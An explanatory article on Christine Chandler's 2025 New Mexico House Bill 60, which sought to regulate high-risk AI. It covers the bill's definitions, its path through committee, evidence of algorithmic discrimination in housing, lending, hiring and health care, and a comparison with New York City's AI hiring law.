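# Christine Chandler's case for regulating high-risk AI and algorithmic discrimination

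## Who is Christine Chandler, and what was House Bill 60?

House Bill 60, the Artificial Intelligence Act, was a 2025 bill in the New Mexico Legislature. It was meant to prevent discrimination by regulating the AI that companies and public bodies use when deciding who gets a job, an apartment, a loan, insurance, medical care, a place in school or legal help. Organisations would have had to tell people when AI played a part, review their systems every year, and let people appeal a decision that went against them. The bill cleared two committees of the state House of Representatives and died without a vote of the full House. Its lead sponsor was Christine Chandler, a Democratic representative from Los Alamos.

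Chandler is a lawyer who served as a county councillor, a probate judge and senior counsel at Los Alamos National Security before she entered the House in January 2019. She represents the 43rd district, which covers Los Alamos County and parts of Sandoval and Santa Fe counties. Jones (2025) reports that she chaired the House Judiciary Committee in 2025, but wrongly calls her a "second-term" Democrat. Ballotpedia's *New Mexico House of Representatives District 43* lists wins in 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2024, so the 2025 session fell in her fourth term. She was the only District 43 candidate on the ballot of November 3, 2026, according to Los Alamos County's *Candidates* (2026), and Hense (2026) records her win in *2026 New Mexico General Election Results*.

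### The bill's terms, applied to one rental application

House Bill 60 has two versions. Chandler and three colleagues filed the first in January 2025, and in late February a committee replaced it with a rewritten version, called a committee substitute. The definitions in the substitute, New Mexico Legislature's *House Judiciary Committee Substitute for House Bill 60* (2025), matter most because the full House would have voted on that version.

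Suppose a woman in Albuquerque applies to rent an apartment. The landlord runs her application through an AI screening program and turns her down partly because of her low score.

The refusal is a *consequential decision*, one that has a material effect on a New Mexico resident's access to housing, or on its cost or terms. A demand for a larger deposit could also count. The bill applies the same definition to decisions about education enrollment, employment, lending and other financial services, health care, insurance and legal services.

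The score is a *substantial factor* in the refusal because the landlord based the decision at least partly on it. The word "substantial" is slightly misleading, since the definition sets no minimum weight and a score that influenced the landlord only a little would still qualify. Because the program's output was a substantial factor in a consequential decision, the program is a *high-risk AI system*. That label depends on what people use a system for, not on how advanced it is.

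The company that offers the screening program in New Mexico is the *developer*. Anyone who deliberately modifies the program in a way that creates a new and foreseeable risk of discrimination also becomes a developer. The landlord, who uses the program to make decisions about people, is the *deployer*. Broadly, developers must document what they sell, and deployers are responsible for how they use it.

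*Algorithmic discrimination* is unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavors a person because of a protected characteristic. The protected characteristics include race, religion, age, disability, national origin, proficiency in English, reproductive health and veteran status. If the program marked applicants down for being born abroad, that would be differential treatment. If it had no data on birthplace but penalised a short American credit history, and immigrants failed far more often as a result, that would be differential impact. In either case, on the natural reading of "unlawful", a gap in rejection rates counts only if it also violates anti-discrimination law.

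The substitute also lists seventeen kinds of technology that do not count as high-risk. Most are uncontroversial, such as spam filters, web hosting, spell-checkers and spreadsheets that only organise data the deployer already has. Anti-fraud technology is listed without conditions, so an insurer's program for flagging suspicious claims might have fallen outside the bill even where a flag led to a denial. The list also includes technology that communicates with consumers in ordinary language to give them information, recommendations or answers. In *Bill Analysis*, written for the Legislative Education Study Committee, Bedeaux (2025) concludes that this exception appears to exempt generative AI such as ChatGPT. The wording looks narrower. It covers a chatbot that answers a prospective tenant's questions, but a landlord who used the same language model to rank applicants would have struggled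 to rely on it.

### From House Bill 184 to House Bill 60

Chandler co-sponsored an earlier bill, House Bill 184 of 2024, that applied only to government. It would have required every state agency to track its AI systems and note whether each one supported a consequential decision, such as setting someone's public benefits or imposing a jail term, according to News From The States' *AI expert tells New Mexico lawmakers to go further with regulation*. The bill passed two House committees but never came up on the House floor, NM Political Report reported.

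The bill's drafter, Mark Edwards of the Legislative Council Service, later told lawmakers that it had been "extremely hard" to find a definition of bias that everyone could accept. The drafters eventually defined it by reference to results that might be an unlawful discriminatory practice under the state's Human Rights Act. House Bill 60 similarly relied on existing law by using the word "unlawful". Borrowing a legal standard avoids a philosophical argument about fairness, but it leaves open how anyone would detect a violation in software. Sandia National Laboratories raised that problem when state analysts asked for comments on House Bill 60, warning that metrics for bias are inconsistent and sometimes conflict.

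Lawmakers kept working on the subject between sessions in the Science, Technology and Telecommunications Committee, of which Chandler was a member. At its May 2024 meeting, Melanie Moses, a computer scientist at the University of New Mexico, said House Bill 184 was "on the right track". She also urged lawmakers not to let anyone hide the reasons for a loan denial or a jail term by claiming trade secrecy, but House Bill 60 kept an exemption for trade secrets. News From The States reported that Chandler instead asked whether a new supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory would strain local electricity and water, and whether the public should have a say in such projects.

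The July 2024 hearing was closer to the eventual content of House Bill 60. Cris Moore, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, an independent research centre, gave a presentation on "black box" systems, which produce a recommendation without explaining how they reached it. Moore acknowledged that AI can be more objective than human judgment and that people can measure its accuracy, but said that it learns from past data and relies on old patterns continuing. Moore wanted to know what data a program uses and where the data come from, whether the people involved understand its recommendations, and whether anyone independent has checked its accuracy. The disclosure provisions of House Bill 60 address many of the same questions.

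At the same hearing, Alisa Lauer, chief of staff in the House majority's leadership office, presented Colorado's new AI law as a model. Colorado had passed it earlier that year, and Lauer said it was known as the first comprehensive AI law in the United States. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to guard against algorithmic discrimination. But Lauer also said that companies could withhold information, that enforcement was weak, and that the law relied on companies to report on and assess themselves. Only Colorado's attorney general could enforce it, because it contained no private right of action, which would let affected people sue. NM Political Report does not quote Chandler from this hearing.

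Chandler's bill followed in January 2025. It kept Colorado's basic design, still leaving deployers to assess their own systems, but added a private right of action. The *Fiscal Impact Report* prepared for the Legislative Finance Committee (Hilla, 2025) describes the bill as "closely aligned" with the Colorado law.

### Two committees and no floor vote

The introduced text of New Mexico Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists four sponsors: Chandler, Andrea Romero, Debra Sariñana and Linda Trujillo. The bill tracker BillTrack50 (2025) adds a fifth, Heather Berghmans. Another tracker, FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), dates the filing to January 9, before the session opened on January 21. The bill then had to pass the Consumer and Public Affairs Committee and the Judiciary Committee, in that order, to reach the House floor.

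At the first hearing, Chandler testified alongside Moore and Steve Wimmer, a technical and policy adviser at the Transparency Coalition (TCAI), an advocacy group that supported the bill. The committee recommended passage in a report dated February 3, according to FastDemocracy. TCAI's *New Mexico is quietly launching one of the best AI transparency bills* (2025) gives the vote as 5–1, but FastDemocracy has no voting records for the bill to confirm that count.

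On February 25 the Judiciary Committee reported "Do Not Pass" on the original bill and "Do Pass" on its own substitute. The committee used this procedure to replace the original text and send the new one forward. The substitute changed the definitions considerably.

| Term | As filed in January | In the February substitute |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Any machine-based system that infers outputs from its inputs | A system that uses machine learning, or that its developer markets or documents as AI |
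| Developer | Anyone who develops or substantially modifies an AI system | Someone doing business in New Mexico who makes an AI system publicly available there, or who modifies a system so as to create or alter a high-risk one |
| Deployer | A person who uses any AI system | A person or public entity that uses a high-risk system to make a consequential decision about a New Mexico resident |
| Substantial factor | Includes AI output that assists in a decision and is capable of influencing it | AI output that serves as at least part of the basis for a decision |
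| Education | Enrollment or "an educational opportunity" | Enrollment only |
| Listed technologies, such as anti-fraud tools | Outside the bill unless they are a substantial factor in a consequential decision | Outside the bill, in most cases without that condition |

For private business, most of these changes narrowed the bill. A programmer who built an AI system at home and never released it counted as a developer under the January text but not under the February text. An office manager who used AI to tidy up a newsletter at first counted as a deployer, though most of the duties applied only to high-risk systems.

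The substitute expanded the bill's reach over government by naming public entities as deployers, which brought back the subject of House Bill 184. Hilla reports that the state courts' administrative office had already estimated $400,000 for extra staff under the original bill, and the substitute was expected to cost more, according to the analysis. The state's Department of Information Technology proposed exempting state agencies entirely, provided that it and the Office of Cybersecurity got explicit authority to oversee the agencies' use of AI.

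Staff analyses from those days are not always reliable about what the substitute says. Bedeaux discusses what "educational opportunity" might mean, although the substitute's list of consequential decisions does not include the phrase. Hilla mentions an exclusion for "narrow procedural tasks" that appears only in the January version.

Chandler chaired the committee that rewrote the bill. The committee is the substitute's formal sponsor, and neither staff analysis names the person behind any particular change, so we can't assume that every clause was her personal choice. But a chair has considerable influence over what leaves the committee, so it would also be wrong to describe the substitute as something opponents did to her bill. She probably either accepted the new text so the bill could advance or preferred it.

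According to a headline in TCAI's *In the news*, the bill was moving to a floor vote in the House, but that vote never took place, and the bill never reached the Senate. FastDemocracy lists its final status as "Action Postponed Indefinitely", dated February 25, the day of the committee's report. The date is probably an artefact of the tracker, because legislative staff issued their fiscal analysis of the substitute a day later, which would have been pointless if the bill had already been postponed indefinitely. More likely, the bill waited for a place on the House calendar until the session ended on March 22. Democrats held 44 of the 70 House seats, so Republican votes alone could not have stopped it. None of the trackers or staff analyses explains why the House did not take it up.

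### What Chandler has said in public

Chandler's known statements about House Bill 60 amount to a few sentences. The best known appeared in January 2025 in *Anti-algorithmic discrimination bill introduced to New Mexico Legislature*, an article in the University of New Mexico's student newspaper, The Daily Lobo. Chandler said that the proposal was not "what some people refer to as a message bill", meaning one filed to make a point without expecting it to pass. "It's a bill that impacts people," she said, adding that she was "dedicated to trying to make sure it moves forward." The bill's progress supports her on this, since it went through both committees in about five weeks, leaving more than three weeks for a floor vote. TCAI prints a slightly different version of the remark, which may be the same statement reworded and is not good evidence of a separate one.

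The Daily Lobo also paraphrases her aim as reducing the harm from algorithms with bias, discrimination and inaccurate information built into them. The other direct quotation is in Jones's February 2025 profile, where Chandler said the bill would protect consumers through testing for discrimination, and called this important "as more companies use AI for screenings for leases, jobs, loans and insurance." According to the profile, AI regulation was among her priorities for the session, but paid family and medical leave came first, and she was also working on a package of public safety bills.

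No op-ed, newsletter, hearing recording or committee minutes containing Chandler's arguments about House Bill 60 have come to light, though some may well exist. She does write for the local press. In *Dist. 43 Rep. Christine Chandler Expresses Appreciation For Extraordinary Show Of Support*, published in the Los Alamos Daily Post, Chandler (2020) thanked voters after her re-election. Her testimony to the Consumer and Public Affairs Committee would probably be the fullest account of her reasoning, but TCAI reports only that she testified. The bill's text is evidence of what she was willing to propose and weaker evidence of her reasons, though it had several sponsors and a committee rewrote it.

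## Which harms does Chandler attribute to automated decisions, and do they occur?

In her 2025 remarks on House Bill 60, Chandler said that companies increasingly use AI to screen people for leases, jobs, loans and insurance. She told Jones that the bill would ensure that AI "does not perpetuate bias", and The Daily Lobo paraphrases her as also being concerned about inaccurate information. "Perpetuate" is a fairly modest word, since it implies that people were already making biased decisions and that software continues the bias.

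Chandler makes no claim in her known remarks about how common the harm is, but some of her allies do. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (2025), a privacy group, wrote to the House Judiciary Committee that the harms were "already happening every day". The Consumer Federation of America (2025) wrote that algorithms often help decide housing, hiring and credit rates "with significant discrimination".

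Chandler's bill covers health care, but she didn't mention it in those remarks. She had a chance to raise it in July 2025, when she led a discussion of AI at a legislative hearing in Los Alamos. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *Rep. Chris Chandler Emphasizes Need To Regulate AI* quotes her there as wanting developers' products to "kind of meet the good housekeeping seal of approval", which treats a biased system much like a faulty appliance. Citizen Portal's *Legislators and experts debate AI risks, deepfakes and possible state regulatory approaches* (2025) attributes the mention of health care to the computer scientist Cris Moore. That summary is weak evidence of who said what, because AI wrote it and it contains the false claim that House Bill 60 stalled on the Senate floor.

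### How bias gets in without the protected trait

To build a typical screening program, a developer gives software the records of past cases, each with an outcome such as "paid the rent" or "missed payments". The software finds which details are associated with each outcome and scores new applicants accordingly. Deleting race or birthplace from the records doesn't prevent unequal results, as an example with invented numbers illustrates.

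Suppose a landlord has records on 1,050 past tenants, only 50 of them immigrants. The records include the length of each tenant's American credit history but not where the tenant was born.

| Past tenants (invented) | Short credit history | Of whom missed payments | Long credit history | Of whom missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in the US | 100 | 40 (40%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| Immigrants | 30 | 3 (10%) | 20 | 2 (10%) |
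| All tenants | 130 | 43 (33%) | 920 | 92 (10%) |

A short credit history signals higher risk among tenants born in the US but not among immigrants, because a reliable person who arrived three years ago also has a short history. But without birthplaces, the software can use only the bottom row, where a short history carries a 33% risk.

The landlord now rejects anyone with a predicted risk above 20%. If 100 people born in the US and 100 immigrants apply, and each group has the same mix of credit histories as before, the program rejects 10 of the US-born applicants and 60 of the immigrants. About 54 of those 60 immigrants would have paid on time.

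Credit history is a *proxy* here, meaning permitted information that partly reveals protected information. The data are also skewed, because they include too few immigrants to change the overall pattern. If the landlord's records had covered 1,000 immigrants instead of 50, the estimated risk for people with short credit histories would have been 14%, and the program would have accepted everyone.

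Data can also be skewed because the recorded outcome is somebody's opinion. A program trained on past hiring decisions tends to reproduce the preferences of the managers who made them. The Daily Lobo's example is an Amazon hiring tool that marked down graduates of women's colleges. Amazon had trained it on a decade of résumés, mostly from men, and abandoned it before the problem was exposed in 2018.

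Consumer Reports (2025), in a letter supporting the bill, cited a résumé-screening program whose best predictors of job performance were playing high school lacrosse and being named Jared. Both were probably proxies for sex, race and family income. The letter also cited an assessment that gave high marks for English to someone who had answered entirely in German. This is an example of Chandler's other worry, inaccuracy, which need not involve discrimination.

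### Health care

A program can also go wrong because its developer chose the wrong outcome for it to predict. The best-documented case, in Consumer Reports' letter, is an algorithm that hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. It was supposed to find the patients who would become sickest, but it predicted whose care would cost the most.

Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published the analysis in *Science* in 2019. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a prediction target that combined health with cost, which cut the measured bias by 84%.

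This is stronger evidence than anything available for the areas Chandler named. The researchers had real patients' scores and medical records, found the cause, and showed that changing the target largely removed the problem. But the evidence is seven years old, and it is little help in estimating how many of today's hospital systems have a similar fault.

Consumer Reports' other medical example was a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It described the tool as only slightly more accurate than flipping a coin. That's a serious failure, but if the tool was equally inaccurate for everyone, the failure was not algorithmic discrimination, and most of House Bill 60 would have had little to do with it.

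### Lending

In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. It used algorithmic models to decide who got a loan and on what terms, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). One variable in the models was the "Cohort Default Rate", the average rate of loan defaults associated with a particular college, which an applicant cannot change. The attorney general alleged that, for one loan product, using this rate penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

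The office also alleged that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary human decisions and failed to test them for unequal effects. The alleged proxy, skewed data and lack of testing closely match what Chandler described. But the company settled these allegations, and the announcement gives no approval rates by race.

The money also covered other complaints, including one about a "Knockout Rule" that automatically denied some applicants because of their immigration status. A person can write a rule like that in one line, without machine learning. Under the February substitute for House Bill 60, the rule might not have counted as AI unless the developer had marketed or documented it as AI.

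Newer systems also make errors and show bias. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested large language models as mortgage agents, which some firms now use alongside human loan officers. On realistic but synthetic loan files, the best commercial models reached 80.8% on F1, a score that falls with both false alarms and missed cases. The models also showed systematic bias in whom they perceived as foreign, and this bias was linked to non-English names. Calibrating the models' confidence raised the top score to 83.6% and reduced the bias. These are benchmark results, so they don't show that any real applicant was denied a loan.

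### Employment

Chandler is right that AI screening is common in hiring. More than 80% of US employers use it, according to surveys cited in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). *Mobley v. Workday*, the leading American case, concerns whether such screening discriminates.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs at companies using its hiring tools and getting none of them. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), some rejections came within hours, which the plaintiffs say raises doubts about whether a person reviewed the applications. They argue that Mobley's résumé could have indicated his race because it lists Morehouse College, a historically Black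 college. They also allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' current staff. Workday disputes this and says its tools look only at job qualifications.

Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but she has let much of the rest proceed:

- In May 2025 she allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a nationwide collective action. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the legal test at that stage as a "low bar".
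- In March 2026 she held that job applicants can sue under federal age law over a practice's unequal effects, as HR Dive (2026) reported.
- In June 2026 she refused to dismiss a claim that the software can weed people out through "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in their work history.

None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated, but Workday's filings of November 10, 2026 address that question. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the age collective, and that Workday argues there is "no evidence" that its AI features scored or ranked the overwhelming majority of them. Of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not. Workday says that applicants described the same rejections and silence at both groups of employers.

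That comparison is weaker than it looks, because people join a lawsuit like this after being turned down for a job, so their accounts would describe rejection whatever the software did. Mobley's record of rejections has a similar weakness as evidence, because roughly twelve in thirteen applications through Workday failed in 2024. The plaintiffs cite figures showing that employers made about 27 million offers on 356 million applications that year.

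A better test would compare rejection rates by age, with the features on and off. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained from the company don't include it. On March 9, 2027, Lin will hear arguments about whether the applicants can continue to sue as a group.

### Housing and insurance

The case closest to Chandler's remark about leases is *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, a Massachusetts class action over a tenant-screening score. The plaintiffs said that the score relied on credit history and did not account for housing vouchers, which pay the landlord much of the rent. They argued that this lowered the scores of Black and Hispanic voucher holders who could afford the apartment. SafeRent denied wrongdoing and settled for about $2.3 million in 2024, before any court had decided whether the score discriminated.

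Language models may create a different housing problem. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) describes a 2024 audit in which GPT-4 directed people of different races to different neighbourhoods, a practice called racial steering. When the researchers gave no race, the recommendations were closest to those for white people. This matters for segregation, but a chatbot that recommends a neighbourhood doesn't decide whether anyone gets a lease. The February substitute would probably have exempted such a chatbot anyway, as technology that gives consumers recommendations in ordinary language.

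The evidence for insurance is thinner, or at least harder to find. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, filed in Illinois in 2022, Black homeowners alleged that the insurer's fraud-detection software flagged their claims for extra scrutiny more often than white homeowners' claims. A federal judge let part of the case go ahead in 2023 because the theory was legally plausible, but did not decide whether the allegations about the software were true. The case is also a poor fit for Chandler's bill, because the substitute exempted anti-fraud technology without conditions.

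### Are human decisions any better?

One objection is that people discriminate too. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Those with typically white names got about 50% more callbacks than identical ones with typically Black names. In the Earnest case, the attorney general objected to the company's discretionary human decisions as well as to the models trained on them, so returning the loan decisions to the same staff would not have made them fair.

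Software is also much easier to test. Researchers routinely give an AI model the same application a thousand times with the name changed, which nobody can do with a loan officer. For example, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models for racial bias, each on 24,024 pairs of résumés from Black and white applicants, and 13 models for gender bias, each on 48,048 pairs. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) uses 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that match on income, credit score and other measures of risk, with a typically Black name on one and a typically white name on the other. Once someone finds a fault, the developer can often fix it, as the hospital algorithm shows.

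This is a good argument against banning AI from these decisions, which Chandler did not propose, but a much weaker one against her bill, because testable software is no fairer until someone tests it. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest had failed to test its software.

Changing the name on an application would not reveal the fault in the invented landlord's program, because the program ignores names and would give both versions the same score. Finding the fault requires data on how immigrants and other tenants actually fared.

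Even with good data, people can disagree about what counts as bias. The Daily Lobo's other example was COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found in 2016 that it produced almost twice as many false positives for Black people as for white people. Its developer replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Researchers have since proved that an imperfect score generally can't be fair in both ways when the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ. COMPAS is also a poor example for House Bill 60 because the bill's consequential decisions did not include criminal sentencing.

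Scale is the best reason to worry more about software than about a biased manager. Fortune (2024) quotes Christine Webber, a lawyer for the plaintiffs in the SafeRent case, who accepted that the old systems were biased too but pointed out that one person could "only make so many biased decisions in one day". More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, although each customer chooses which features to switch on and how to configure them. If a prejudiced manager turns down an applicant, the applicant can try another company, but that may not help if both companies use the same faulty program.

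## How would disclosure, testing and a right to appeal address those harms?

In February 2025 Chandler told Jones that House Bill 60 would tackle bias "by including testing for discrimination protocols". In July she spoke of a "good housekeeping seal of approval", the Los Alamos Daily Post reported. She was talking about regulating AI in general, and the phrase suggests something stronger than her bill. The real Good Housekeeping seal goes to products that the magazine's staff have evaluated, but House Bill 60 did not require anyone outside the company to check a system before it went on sale.

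The bill doesn't expressly order regular bias tests either, so Chandler's description fits its aim better than its wording. A deployer's annual assessment must list the metrics used to evaluate the system and say whether the evaluation used test data, but a deployer that used none could apparently satisfy that clause by saying so. The closest the bill comes to requiring tests is a single review of each system, due 120 days after the state issues its rules, to ensure that the system is not causing algorithmic discrimination. But a company that never tested would struggle to show that it had used reasonable care, and the state could have required tests in its rules.

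The main argument for disclosure comes from Chandler's allies. Consumer Reports argued that civil rights and consumer protection laws already cover AI, but that cases are hard to bring because the systems are "black boxes" and replace human decision-makers who have intentions. A tenant who suspects a landlord of prejudice can at least ask about the landlord's motives, but a score has no motives to ask about, and the tenant may not know that one was used. Consumer Reports therefore called the bill "an essential patch" for existing law.

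### The rental application, from start to finish

Take the woman in Albuquerque whose landlord turned her down partly because of a low score. Suppose she moved to the United States three years ago, and the screening program has the fault described earlier, so it lowers her score because her American credit history is short.

Under the committee substitute, the developer must use reasonable care to protect her from foreseeable discrimination. It must also give the landlord documentation on the program's intended uses and limitations, how the developer checked it for bias, and whether anyone independent has studied it. A summary of the training data must include the proportion of each age, ethnic, gender and racial group, but the list omits birthplace. The developer could therefore disclose everything required without revealing how few immigrants the data covered. According to Hilla, the state's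 Health Care Authority objected to the same gap in the January text and wanted the list to cover every protected group.

The landlord must have a risk management policy that meets state standards, and must write an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification to the program. The assessment covers the program's purpose, data, performance and discrimination risks, but only as far as the landlord reasonably knows them. The landlord may reuse the developer's documents, and most small landlords probably would, so their assessments would depend heavily on the developer's honesty and competence.

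Before using the score, the landlord must tell the woman directly that a program will play a part in the decision, what the program is for and whom to contact. She can't opt out, although she could apply elsewhere.

After the refusal, she is entitled to a plain-language statement explaining the main reasons, how the score contributed, and the types and sources of data the program used. She can also correct wrong personal data. Correction would help if the program had confused her with someone who had an eviction record, but her credit history is short and accurate, so she has nothing to correct.

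An appeal is more promising, since a human reviewer could look at the applicant's rent receipts and see that she always pays. But the bill guarantees human review only "if technically feasible". It sets no deadline for the appeal and doesn't require the landlord to hold the apartment, so she could win after someone else had moved in.

She also couldn't learn from the statement that the program rejects immigrants six times as often as people born in the US, because that comparison requires the results for all applicants. The landlord's assessment might contain them, but she has no right to see it. The state Department of Justice can request a copy, which is then exempt from public records law.

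If the developer discovers that the program has probably caused discrimination, or gets a credible report of it from a landlord, it has 90 days to disclose the risks to the department and to every customer it knows to have the program. This is one of the bill's better ideas, because the other landlords would learn of a problem that one had discovered. But a tenant's complaint alone does not trigger the duty. The developer has to submit documentation only when the department asks for it, and neither version of the bill requires a list of users. The Daily Lobo reported otherwise, saying the developer would have to send the department all its documentation and a list of all known users within 90 days.

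Once the department had issued its rules, due by January 1, 2027, either the department or the woman could sue. She could ask a court to declare that the landlord or developer had violated the act, or to order them to comply, and she could claim attorney fees. Neither remedy would compensate her for renting a more expensive apartment. But she may have been able to seek money under the state's Unfair Practices Act, which has its own remedies, because the bill makes every violation an unfair practice under that act.

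Kara Williams, a law fellow at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), testified for the bill. EPIC (2025) welcomed the private right of action as a way for residents to hold companies accountable. In her written testimony, Williams praised the bill for leaving out loopholes found in other states' bills, but said EPIC would have preferred an outright ban on algorithmic discrimination. Consumer Reports also wanted a ban. Under a duty of care, a developer that takes reasonable precautions has met its obligation even if its program discriminates. This matters less because the bill preserves existing legal claims, so the woman could still sue under ordinary anti-discrimination law.

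### What the February rewrite changed in practice

The narrower definitions would have made no difference to this applicant, because her landlord relied on a score from a machine-learning program. They could have mattered if the landlord had used an AI-written summary of her references. The January text would have covered that summary as "content" that helped with the decision. The February definition of a substantial factor lists decisions, scores, labels, predictions and recommendations, and a plain summary is none of these.

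The committee also changed the small-deployer exemption. The January version covered deployers with fewer than fifty full-time employees, and the February version covered those whose system affects fewer than fifty consumers. Under the new test, a landlord with three employees and 300 applicants would have lost the exemption, and a company with 800 employees that screened 30 people could have gained it. The new test makes more sense because the harm depends on how many people a system affects, but the bill doesn't set a period for counting them.

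The exemption covers only impact assessments, so the applicant would still get her notice, reasons and appeal. In both versions, a deployer qualifies only if it also avoids training the system on its own data, uses the system only as the developer intended, and shows consumers any assessment the developer has supplied. The system must also continue learning from other people's data. Read literally, this condition excludes a small landlord whose program never changes after purchase, which is probably a drafting mistake.

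The February text weakened businesses' legal defences. Under the January text, a company sued by the state had a permanent defence if it found and fixed the violation itself and followed an approved risk framework. The February text limited the defence to one year after the state's rules came out and required the company to meet five conditions. Few companies could have met them, because a company had to find the violation through its own testing or review and cure it within seven days of the violation, yet also prove that reasonable diligence could not have discovered it. A separate 90-day period for fixing violations would have ended when the rules came out.

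In *ETA Concerns With HB 60* (2025), the Electronic Transactions Association, the payments industry's trade group, asked lawmakers to delete the clause that kept anti-fraud tools covered by the bill when they influenced a consequential decision. The committee's substitute deleted that clause but did not adopt the group's request to replace "financial service" with "consumer lending decision". The timing is consistent with lobbying, but also with the committee agreeing with one of the group's points on its merits.

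### New York City's hiring law

New York City has a similar law. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains the main measure, the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The invented rental program accepts 40 of 100 immigrants and 90 of 100 people born in the US, a ratio of 0.44. An audit like this would catch the disparity if the auditor knew where people were born. New York's law sets no minimum ratio, and a low ratio does not in itself violate the law.

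For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found only 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used such tools, and employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call it "null compliance" when outsiders can't tell an exempt company from one that is ignoring the law.

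Employers also have a reason not to publish an audit, since a low ratio could help someone sue them. In a companion study, some auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

Many of the published audits were poor. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 up to November 2024, and 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Employers could pool data, so a company might post an audit that included few or none of its own applicants. In at least one case, the auditor used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores.

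The city did little about this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 audit in which the State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible agency. The agency found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

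House Bill 60 avoided some of these weaknesses. It covered developers as well as the companies using their products, required an explanation after a refusal, and let people sue instead of waiting for an agency to act. Its definition of a substantial factor also gave companies less room to exempt themselves. But a landlord who wrongly believed the bill didn't apply would send no notice, and the applicant would have no way of knowing she should have received one. New Mexico's Higher Education Department raised much the same problem in Hilla's report.

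The bill was weaker than New York's law in one respect, because it didn't require an independent auditor or publication of the assessments. Gerchick and colleagues could expose bad audits in New York because employers had to post them, but nobody outside the state government could have done the same study under New Mexico's bill.

### Objections to the design

The US Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill in a letter from its technology policy director, Richards (2025), who called Chandler's goal "laudable". He objected mainly to the private right of action, which he said had a long record of abuse, particularly against small businesses. The bill's limits on what consumers could win partly address this concern. But attorney fees can exceed the value of a dispute over one apartment, and the bill's defences applied only when the state sued. The Chamber's concern is reasonable for small landlords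 who make honest mistakes. Its statistic that 98% of small businesses use AI-enabled tools is less persuasive, because most such tools have nothing to do with consequential decisions.

Richards also warned that the bill might conflict with existing state law but did not name a statute. Mendez (2025), in *Agency Bill Analysis*, reviewed the January text for the state Department of Justice and listed no such conflict, though this was a staff analysis, not a formal legal opinion. Mendez noted that the bill could not restrict anyone's ability to comply with municipal law, which might let a city weaken the act locally. The substitute kept that wording.

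The Software & Information Industry Association thought the definitions were too broad. Its state policy manager, Wilson (2025), preferred a Virginia bill under which AI output counts only if it is the "principal basis" for a decision. New York City's experience is a strong argument against this. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrides other conclusions, and Consumer Reports' *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals* points out that companies decide for themselves whether their tools meet that test. Under Virginia's wording, the landlord could say that the score was one consideration among several and owe the applicant nothing. The broad definition also covers tools with little influence, but that seems acceptable because it makes the rule harder to evade.

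The payments group also objected to human appeals, arguing that people cannot replace software at tasks such as calculating a credit score. That is true, but the person hearing the woman's appeal doesn't need to recalculate anything to see that she has paid her rent.

State agencies worried about cost. Hilla's January report put it at "indeterminate but minimal", but by late February the Department of Justice expected a "significant but indeterminate" cost, according to Bedeaux. The bill included no money for enforcement, though the department would have had time to request some in its next budget. New Mexico's department would have had to police seven kinds of decision, while New York's agency struggled with a law that covered only hiring and promotion.

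The Economic Development Department said compliance costs could discourage innovation. The Transparency Coalition, an ally, replied in *The New Mexico Artificial Intelligence Act (HB 60) explained in plain language* (2025) that the bill protected scientific research and pre-market testing. That doesn't address the cost of paperwork once a product is on sale. There is no record of Chandler answering any of these objections individually, but the Los Alamos Daily Post reports that she wanted to regulate AI without stifling its growth.

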